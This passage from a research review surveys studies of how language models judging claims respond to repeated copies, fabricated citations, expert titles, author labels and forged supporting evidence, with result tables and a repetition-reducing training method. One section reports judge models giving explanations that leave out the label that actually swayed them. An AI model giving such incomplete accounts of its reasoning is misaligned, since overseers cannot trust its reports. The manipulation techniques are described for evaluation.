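Most models abstained in only a minority of cases, whether or not the tables had sources. None of the three Gemma models gave the option to abstain more than 20% of the probability on average, and Gemma 3 4B gave it less than 2%. A few other models abstained most of the time. The ranking of sources persisted when models could abstain, so it was not merely a product of forcing them to choose. Developers of fact-checkers therefore can't assume that a model offered the label "unsure" will use it when the evidence is evenly balanced.

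### Majorities and repeated text

If two sources contradict a third, a model might favor their version because two sources give it or because it takes up more of the prompt. To separate these explanations, Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media accounts, the type of source the models preferred least. They arranged the accounts' version in three ways and measured how far each shifted the source preference from its value with one account and one table.

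| What opposed the government's table | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.90 points |
| One table that named both accounts as its sources | 6.17 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.04 points |

The models read conflicting dates, one from two accounts and the other from a government registry. When each account had its own table, all 13 models preferred the accounts' date. When the two accounts shared one table, the models preferred the government's date, though only the layout had changed. Repeating a single account's table had nearly as large an effect as adding a second account with its own table, and at least 12 of the 13 models then preferred the repeated date. Most of the models' apparent preference for the majority was therefore a response to repeated text.

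Bayes' rule shows how far this departs from a sound judgment. Suppose the registry's report multiplies the odds of its date by 10, and an account's report multiplies the odds of the rival date by 2. If the two dates start out equally likely, the odds of the registry's date are 5 to 1 (10 ÷ 2), a probability of 83%. A second, independent account lowers the odds to 2.5 to 1 (10 ÷ 4), or 71%. If the first account just repeats its report, the probability should stay at 83%. If the registry were less reliable, two independent accounts could rightly outweigh it, so siding with a majority isn't necessarily a mistake.

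Most models came to prefer an unattributed table to an attributed one once the unattributed table appeared twice. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, which suggests that a named source partly counteracts it. Schuster and colleagues compare the pattern to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before.

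Newer models do not all react this way. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two observers disagreed, for example about where an object was. Repeating one report shifted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by only 2.7 percentage points. The shift was 17.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and 23.0 points in the opposite direction for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The scenarios were in prose and described where each report came from, so either the newer models or the different design could explain the contrast. Copied news stories raise the same problem of repetition on a larger scale.

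### Reducing the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to tell the models to identify which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility. The instruction added: "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It moved all four model families back towards their original ranking, but in most cases it did not restore the original preference. The largest Llama model was the main exception. The instruction generally helped more when one account's table appeared twice than when two accounts had a table each. It was slightly less effective without the sentence about repetition.

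The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to ignore repetition. They kept an unchanged copy of the model, called the teacher, and adjusted a second copy, called the student, by training a small set of added parameters. Each training example consisted of two prompts that were identical except that one of them repeated a table. The student's task was to answer both prompts as the teacher answered the one without repetition. Training minimised this quantity, called the loss:

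**loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)**

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. The first part of the loss keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

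For example, suppose the teacher gives the registry's answer a probability of 80%. The student also gives it 80% when the prompt has no repetition, but only 40% when the rival table appears twice. The first part of the loss is zero. In the second part, D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33, so the loss is about 0.27. The student can reduce the loss only by raising the 40% towards 80%.

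The researchers used 1,500 examples based on 12 of the invented subjects, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. They finished with 200 training steps on the first part of the loss alone, to protect the original preferences. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics card. They then tested the student on the other 361 subjects with government and social media sources, neither of which had appeared in training, and added the instruction to assess credibility. These are the averages of seven runs, in percentage points:

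| | Government against no source | Government against social media |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government, original model | 29.6 | 3.4 |
| Preference for government, after the remedy | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| Shift caused by repetition, original model | 45.9 | 33.2 |
| Shift caused by repetition, after the remedy | 9.55 | 7.2 |

The remedy cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in the comparison with no source and by 78.3% in the comparison with social media. In the first comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. In the second, that preference more than doubled. The increase was a side effect, since the training was meant to leave ordinary preferences unchanged, and the added instruction may have caused it. The shifts after the remedy are smaller than the preferences, so a repeated table should no longer reverse the ranking, although the margin over social media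 is only about two points.

Because the student learned to copy the teacher, this method preserves a model's existing preferences, including unjustified ones. Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one small model, using the same kind of table for training and testing, and say they do not know whether it would work in more realistic settings. They also acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their experiment. Duplicates are harder to find in real documents, which rarely repeat each other word for word.

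### From breaking ties to weighing evidence

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, little except the source could distinguish the two versions. Neither table was true, and neither supported its date with evidence such as a birth certificate. If a source's name moves a model from 50% to 67% in these conditions, it has doubled the odds of one of two equally supported claims. The same name might have very little influence on a claim that strong evidence contradicts. In the earlier example of the hospital's emergency ward, doubling the odds would raise the probability that the ward had closed only from 11% to 20%. The results therefore can't show how often a government's or newspaper's name would lead a fact-checker to accept a false claim.

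The format may also have affected the results. The researchers used tables to remove the differences in style, detail and plausibility found among news articles. The models also answered with a single letter, without first reasoning step by step, though some evidence suggests that reasoning would have changed little. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models paragraphs from real web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions. Asking the models to reason shifted the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, the models had already answered once before they were asked to reason, and larger changes in opposite directions could average out to a small shift.

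Zhang and colleagues' scenarios come closer to a real judgment because they include each source's record. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved towards the observer who now had the better one. In a separate version of each scenario, they added a trusted record that stated the answer. These are the results for six of the models on the 300 main scenarios:

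| | Identified the better source | Shift when the records were swapped | Correct once a trusted record gave the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 100.0% |

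All six models could identify the observer with the better record, but they differed greatly in whether they used that information. Zhang and colleagues do not treat any of the choices as correct, but Bayes' rule favours one. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, while one that is right seven times in eight makes its answer seven times more likely than the alternative. If nothing else separates the reports, a model should always choose the better source's answer, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.8-27B gave the record too little weight. A test that counted every effect of a source as bias would have wrongly ranked Qwen3.8-27B above GPT-6 Sol.

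The results in the last column are reassuring for cases in which a record settles the question. But the prompt had told the models to trust that record, so they may have been deferring to another authority. The experiment does not show that they would reach the right answer by examining the quality of the evidence.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that impossible statistics can make a source more influential with language models. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company had kept. One source disagreed with the others and described a plausible method. In some versions it also gave valid statistics, and in others impossible ones, such as a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for the number of customers. The impossible statistics increased the source's influence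 about 74% as much as the valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed the claim about customers on its own, they identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. Telling them to check the statistics made some models trust the impossible figures less, but it also reduced their trust in valid ones.

A source can also lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions attributing a particular wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of eight models switched to that answer on 45% to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without the note. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the same tendency, with more credible sources having more influence. In these tests, the only evidence against the source was what the model had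 learned in training. A fact-checker that retrieves documents should have more evidence against a false claim, but this will help only if the model examines the documents' contents.

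## Citations, expert names and author labels

A news story can name an authority alongside evidence or instead of it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of features in news that may bias readers, gives two versions of a story about an invented scientist, Dr Helena Marsh. In one, Marsh is "a leading nutrition expert" who warns that a product's new formula may be devastating for children. In the other, she led a study of 4,200 people and reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes. Only the second version contains anything a fact-checker could examine. *BAIT* counts quoting an expert as a fault only when the credential takes the place of evidence.

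In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much such credentials influence a model. They asked models which of two answers was better, had another model add an invented citation to one answer, and counted how often the choice stayed the same. They credit Chen and colleagues with showing earlier that fabricated citations can disrupt a model's judgments. Later experiments attached citations to claims known to be true or false, which is closer to fact-checking.

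### Invented citations on false claims

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, built a collection called FalseCite from about 82,000 false claims. Some came from FEVER, a set of short statements based on Wikipedia. The researchers made the others from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, by turning wrong answers into statements. They then added phrases such as "Researchers from ... found that", with either a random source or one that suited the subject. These are the percentages of replies that contained false information:

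| | No citation | Random source | Source suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 63.6 | 61.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6 | 53.3 | 45.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 62.5 | 77.9 | 70.8 |

The increases are large, but the scoring was weak. GPT-4.1 judged which replies contained false information, and it had been right only 75.2% of the time on a standard test of that task. The citations also seem to have influenced its judgments. In one example, it approved a false statement, attributed to the *Wall Street Journal*, about a basketball team, and Mao and colleagues think it did so because the citation was plausible. It still marked replies with wholly implausible citations as false, so some of the difference between random and suitable sources may come from the scoring.

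FalseCite also has no true claims. If errors on false claims increase, a citation may be making models more willing to accept any claim or worse at judging claims in general. An experiment needs true claims to separate these explanations.

### Adding true claims

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, used 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true and half false. They presented each claim once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, for a total of 220,564 prompts, and also without a citation for comparison. Each citation gave an author, a publication and a year. A "real" citation named a publication that existed, whether or not it supported the claim. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim.

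Three small models received all the prompts, and four others received a balanced sample of 15,000. The table shows the percentage of replies with errors on that sample, and whether a fabricated citation raised or lowered errors on false claims:

| | True claims, no citation | True claims, fabricated citation | False claims, no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
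| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 39.9 | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6 | 37.3 | 21.0 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 17.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5 | 22.7 | 11.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9 | 40.6 | 21.5 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 42.2 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 19.4 | No clear change |

Fabricated citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues used slightly different baselines to calculate the increases for the three small models. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors by 6.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, by 13.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and by an amount between the two in GPT 5.4 mini. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, they increased errors on false claims by at most 4.6 points.

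Khurana and colleagues say that true claims with fabricated citations produced the most errors in every model, but in their figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims without any citation. Fabricated citations did increase errors on true claims in all seven models.

If models simply deferred to authority, a citation should help them with true claims and mislead them about false ones. No model showed this pattern:

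| If a citation makes a model... | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims | Models that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| more willing to accept a claim | Fall | Rise | None |
| more doubtful of a claim | Rise | Fall | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| worse at judging any claim | Rise | Rise | Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B, Phi-4 Mini |

In the models that became more doubtful, a fabricated citation seems to have reduced false acceptance but increased false rejection. This would have looked like an improvement on a test like FalseCite, which has only false claims. An average over all claims also hides the tradeoff, since Llama's large increase in errors on true claims and large decrease in errors on false ones nearly cancel out.

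Doubting a fabricated citation is reasonable, but it doesn't automatically justify doubting the claim. On the open web, false claims may carry bad citations more often than true ones. In this experiment, true and false claims carried fabricated citations equally often, so the presence of one had a likelihood ratio of 1, though the models did not have this information.

Real citations also increased errors on true claims, in six of the seven models. In GPT 5.4 mini, they raised errors by 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations.

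These errors can include more than wrong verdicts on whether a claim is true. The models wrote free replies, and another model, Qwen3-8B, marked whether each one contained an error, with the correct answer in its prompt. A human check of 1,500 replies found high agreement with its marks. But a reply might confirm a true claim and still count as an error because it invented a detail about the cited study, so the increase in errors on true claims may not consist entirely of false rejections.

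### Fields, formats and famous journals

The effect was greatest for general knowledge. With a fabricated citation, Llama 3.1 8B made errors on 77.9% of true general-knowledge claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 77.4% and GPT 5.4 mini on 68.9%. Error rates generally rose least for legal claims.

The real citations in the general-knowledge set are flawed. Its claims came from FEVER, which does not supply scholarly references, so Khurana and colleagues filled in authors, publications and years from the science, law and medicine sets. A true statement about a pop group could have a "real" citation to a medical paper. This flaw did not produce the very high error rates above, which involve fabricated citations, but it spoils the comparison between real and fabricated citations in the general-knowledge set, which supplied about a fifth of all the claims.

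A mismatch between a citation's field and the claim's field can itself cause errors. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation, but on 35.7% with a citation from another field. Citations from another field also caused more errors on legal claims in the other six models, though the difference was not always significant. Mismatches had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 overall, so they can't explain its large increase in errors on true claims.

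The citation format also mattered, and no format was safe for every model. Opening a claim with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful in six. Footnotes slightly reduced errors in Gemma 3 4B but increased them in Phi-4 Mini.

The prestige of the publication had hardly any effect on error rates. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 publications into four tiers, using journal rankings where they existed. Error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, and no model's error rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The apparent origin of the author's surname made no meaningful difference either.

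This seems to conflict with the strong preferences models show between news outlets and between types of source. But the experiments that found those preferences often gave models little besides the source to choose by. Khurana and colleagues gave models one claim at a time, often on a subject the models had learned about in training.

### The rank of an expert

Prestige has a much clearer effect when it comes from the job title of someone who endorses a particular answer. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line saying that a certain person "thinks the answer is" one of the options. For the medical questions, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

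Wrong suggestions generally did more harm when they came from someone of higher rank. A small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical set correctly without a suggestion. These are the changes in its accuracy when the suggestion was wrong:

| Who suggested the wrong answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points |
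| Chief resident | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points |

The physician's wrong suggestions also made the model more confident in its answers. But when the physician suggested the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points, to 92.4%.

Whether following the physician is a fault depends on how often physicians are right. The model's accuracy was 92.4% with a correct suggestion and 18.7% with a wrong one. If physicians are right with probability *p*, and find the same questions hard or easy as this experiment assumed, then the model's expected accuracy is:

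**accuracy = 92.4% × p + 18.7% × (1 − p)**

Following real physicians as this model did would raise its accuracy above the 54.3% it reaches on its own whenever *p*, the share of questions they answer correctly, is above about 48%. If they are right 80% of the time, its accuracy would be about 78%. The model would still get some questions wrong that it could have answered correctly alone, and someone could deceive it simply by inventing a physician.

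Mammen and colleagues report that models trained to reason were about as susceptible as the others. However, they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting those models reason first, so the result does not show whether reasoning would have protected the models.

According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), researchers tested 20 models and found that they accepted medical errors more often in hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. The two kinds of text differ in style and content as well as source, so the apparent authority of a doctor is only one possible explanation.

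### The same statement under different authors

An author label can also lower a model's agreement with a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models each wrote 50 statements per topic on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates and the sovereignty of Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0% to 100%. It rated every statement once without an author and once with each of nine author labels, such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of a model, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models.

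Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. It fell in all four models when the author was given as "a person from China", and fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 points over all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. Grok 2's fell by 14.2 points on politics and international relations, while o3-mini's and Mistral's changed by less than 5 points. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study, mentions reductions of up to 75% on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, much larger than these average declines.

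Author labels can change how strongly a model agrees with a statement, and the models' explanations suggest why. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% with the author given as "a person" and 0% with "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was given as "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the statement did not fit the American system.

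The models seem to have judged whether the statement matched the view expected of such an author, instead of judging the statement itself. Germani and Spitale argue that the effect did not reflect hostility to a nationality. Its direction also varied by topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

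Labels naming another model as the author had much smaller effects. Three of the four models gave lower ratings when the author was "an LLM" than when no author was named, but by less than one point.

The statements were opinions, so the ratings cannot show whether the labels would lead models to accept false claims or reject true ones. They do show that a label can change the question a model answers. A fact-checker may be surprised that a certain person made a claim, but that isn't evidence that the claim is false.

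### Influences that explanations leave out

DeepSeek's explanations named the author's nationality, so a reader could have noticed its influence. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found a case in which the explanations never mentioned the label. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two texts and briefly explain why. The models compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, judging their quality rather than whether news was true.

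The researchers added a sentence about the author of each response, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." They swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge model chose the first response when it had the more favourable label. GPT-4o chose the first response in 62 of 100 pairs when its author was labelled an expert and the other's was labelled unknown. It did so in 44 when the labels were swapped, a difference of 18 percentage points.

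| Labels compared | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human and unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human and language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model and unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

All the shifts favour the author that people would probably consider more trustworthy. With only 100 pairs in each test, shifts of three to seven points could easily be chance, so the larger ones deserve more weight. The evidence about experts comes from a single comparison with one model. The largest shift came from dates, with GPT-4o choosing the first answer 30 points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were reversed.

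None of the explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities of the text, such as clarity and completeness. This is partly because the prompt for the question-answering pairs told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, and asked for only a brief reason. But the choices they explained changed when only the label changed, so the explanations were incomplete at best.

In contrast, Ye and colleagues found judges that openly preferred answers with citations, including fake ones. This may be because the citations were inside the answers and looked like one of their merits, while Marioriyad and colleagues stated the author separately. Either way, a developer can't assume a cue had no influence just because the judge's explanation doesn't mention it. A cue-swap test, in which the judge assesses the same item twice with only one cue changed, is more reliable.

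### Speakers' job titles in news claims

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, swapped the gender of speakers' job titles on real political claims. They took 8,243 statements from LIAR, a collection of statements that PolitiFact had checked. Each speaker's title could be written in a neutral, a male and a female form, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six models labelled each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE" with each title, in five separate runs.

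One statement, which PolitiFact had rated false, was that President Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves. GPT-4.1 Mini correctly rejected it from a "Judge" and a "Female Judge" but accepted it from a "Male Judge". The share of statements that a model labeled differently for at least two of the three titles ranged from 9.8% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.1% for Llama 3.2 3B.

These figures probably overstate the effect of gender, because some of the labels would have changed anyway. The models ran with their usual randomness, and Chalehchaleh and colleagues did not report how often a label changed when the title stayed the same. Lai repeated one prompt and found that labels can be unstable even without randomness.

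Random changes should be equally likely in both directions, so a consistent direction is better evidence. Gemma-3 12B labelled 3.3 percentage points more statements false with the male title than with the neutral one, and 2.3 points more than with the female one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were 2.6 and 2.3 points. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 leaned against female speakers by less than one point. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant lean.

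GPT-4.1 Mini did show another pattern that randomness can't easily explain. The neutral title alone produced a different label for 7.4% of statements, compared with 3.0% for the male title and 3.5% for the female one. Whether the title mentioned gender seems to have affected this model more than which gender it mentioned. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have made it more consistent when a prompt mentions gender. Another possible reason is that titles such as "Male U.S. Representative" are unusual in news.

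A speaker's gender is almost no evidence of whether a particular statement is true, so even small consistent effects of gender on a model's labels are faults. These effects are much smaller than the total number of changed labels suggests, though, and an audit that counted only changes would confuse instability with bias.

### Persuasive evidence that is false

Removing names and titles would not protect a judge from false evidence in the documents themselves. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. The hardest claims stayed close to the original article but omitted important context or subtly changed the reasoning.

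Working in separate roles, GPT-4.1 drafted supporting evidence for each claim, looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote the evidence to remove them. The resulting evidence contained authority cues, including invented expert statements and supposed leaks. Human experts considered 89.5% of it credible.

The researchers asked models to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings for the hardest claims:

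| | No evidence | First draft | One revision | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report that the models' belief ratings rose by 93% on average. The first drafts of the supporting text had little effect and slightly lowered GPT-5's ratings, so adding supporting text was not enough. Ratings rose much more once revision had removed obvious conflicts with known facts. Qwen-turbo gave higher ratings when it reasoned, perhaps because reasoning from consistent evidence led it to the false conclusion.

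The evidence also raised ratings of false claims from 16 existing collections. GPT-5's average rating for these claims rose from 1.65 without evidence to 3.02 with evidence that had been revised three times. Even a single piece of revised evidence had a large effect.

Giving some weight to such documents is defensible. A judge that can't distinguish them from genuine reports should give them the weight that reports of that kind usually deserve, and less if fabrication is common. To do better, it would need to check the documents against independent sources, which the experiment did not allow.

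Wan and colleagues tried warning the judge instead. A second model described the likely deceptive purpose of each piece of evidence, and the judge received this description before the evidence. GPT-5's average rating of the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, and to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it had also written the evidence. The main results cover only false claims, so they don't show whether similar warnings would make a judge reject true claims with genuine evidence.

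## Many copies of one news report

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) sell their stories to other outlets, which often print them word for word. If ten newspapers print the same agency story about the hospital's emergency ward, only one reporter has looked into the claim. The ten articles form a copy chain, a group of reports that repeat one original and so count as one source. A judge that counts them as ten sources will become far too confident in the claim.

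### Why copies add no evidence

In the earlier example, the claim about the ward had a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 0.25, and the newspaper's report had a likelihood ratio of 10. If more newspapers with equally good records report the closure, the probability depends on whether they did their own reporting:

| Number of reports | All independent | All copies of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
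| 2 | 96% | 71% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 71% |

Three independent reports raise the odds that a story is true from 0.25 to 250, because each one multiplies the odds by 10. A copy leaves the odds unchanged. If a second newspaper reprints half of the agency's stories without checking any of them, each story the agency runs has a 50% chance of being reprinted, whether it is true or false. The reprints are therefore no evidence either way, however many there are.

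Some reports fall between these extremes. If the second newspaper's editor phones the hospital first, and so prints half of the agency's true stories but only a quarter of its false ones, the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 2. It then raises the probability from 71% to 83%.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such partly dependent reports are worth. In their puzzles, a source passes on a yes-or-no fact through three reports, each of which is right 65% of the time. Dependence is the correlation between one report's being right and another's, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely and all three reports say "yes", the results are:

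| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Even moderate dependence removes most of the value of the second and third reports.

According to *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), readers find a claim about equally credible whether five articles cite five different sources or all cite the same one. Telling readers to pay attention to the sources does not remove this effect. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024) calls it an illusion of consensus and mentions the possible explanation that readers assume the five sources were not truly independent anyway.

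### How much news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in 200,000 English articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. Their program broke the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping sequences of five words. It then compared articles from different outlets using the Jaccard similarity:

**similarity = number of sequences in both articles ÷ number of sequences in either article**

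The score runs from 0, for two texts with no sequence in common, to 1, for identical texts. To avoid comparing every article with every other, the program estimated the scores with MinHash, a standard method that uses a short numerical summary of each text. The program then linked pairs with an estimated score of about 0.6 or more and joined the linked pairs into chains.

The program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many copies. Of the 12,243 chains of near-copies, 7,550 included only two outlets and 165 included more than ten.

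The researchers then labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the copying. Agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, newspapers with the same owner for 40, other licensed material such as columns for 22, press releases for eight, and a republished article for one. The remaining 27 were errors, in which unrelated articles shared text such as a login notice. Deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles removed most of these errors and left the overall share of copied articles at 18.9%.

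An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether a pair was dependent. The labels show that searching for an agency's name would miss some copies, because newspapers with a common owner can share a story that no agency wrote.

### What judges do with copies

To test whether judges count copies as confirmation, Metales and colleagues gave four models claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers. A prompt contained one or more one-sentence reports, each labelled with an invented outlet. For example, the *Metro Tribune*, *Riverside News* and *Daily Courier* all reported that Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima. The judge had to answer "True" or "False". The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. These are the false acceptance rates on 80 false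 claims:

| | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. Adding two copies of a report made Llama and phi4 much more likely to accept the claims than a single report did. For Llama, 52 of the 80 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance, and none changed the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims with one report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

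The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompts distinguished the two. The error is that their acceptance rates changed when they saw three copies of a report instead of one.

Even that change is not always clearly a mistake. Three reporters working separately could use almost the same words to say that someone was born in Lima. The judge saw only these short sentences, and their similarity may suggest copying but doesn't prove it. Identical full articles would be much stronger evidence of a common source.

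Copies also raised acceptance when the judges could answer "Unsure", so the effect did not come from forcing them to choose. phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims when it had one report and 96% when it had three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%, and to 100% when the three reports had different wordings. Both models mostly answered "Unsure" when they had a single report, which is sensible for a claim about an unknown person, but many of those answers changed to "True" when they had copies.

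Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that ran out of space before giving a verdict and were counted as rejections. Excluding these raises its acceptance rate with ten copies from 50% to 61%, still well below 90%. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop either, because it accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared alongside seven reports on other subjects. The researchers did not find the cause.

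Judges were much harder to persuade of false claims that contradicted what they had learned in training. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of such claims from 7% to 24%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 6% to 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. This fits a broader result in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which tested 12 models and found that a suggested answer was more persuasive if the model had already assigned it a higher probability.

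Prior knowledge is less helpful with news, which often reports that a known fact has changed. The judges in the copying experiment accepted true updates about as rarely as false claims. With three copies, phi4 accepted 20% of the updates and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11%. A judge that rejects copied falsehoods because they contradict its training will therefore also reject a lot of real news.

### Outlets' names and notes about the source

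The first experiment changed both the number of reports and the number of outlets. Metales and colleagues separated the two by keeping three identical reports and changing only the labels or adding information about their origin. These are the false acceptance rates for the same 80 claims:

| Three identical reports | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From three invented outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
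| From one invented outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| From Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| From three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| From three outlets, with a table of origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Llama responded only to the number of outlets. Three reports from the same outlet had no more effect on it than one. Phi4 responded to both repetition and extra outlets. Schuster and colleagues had found that repeating a single account's table was nearly as effective as adding a second account, so models evidently differ in which of the two affects them.

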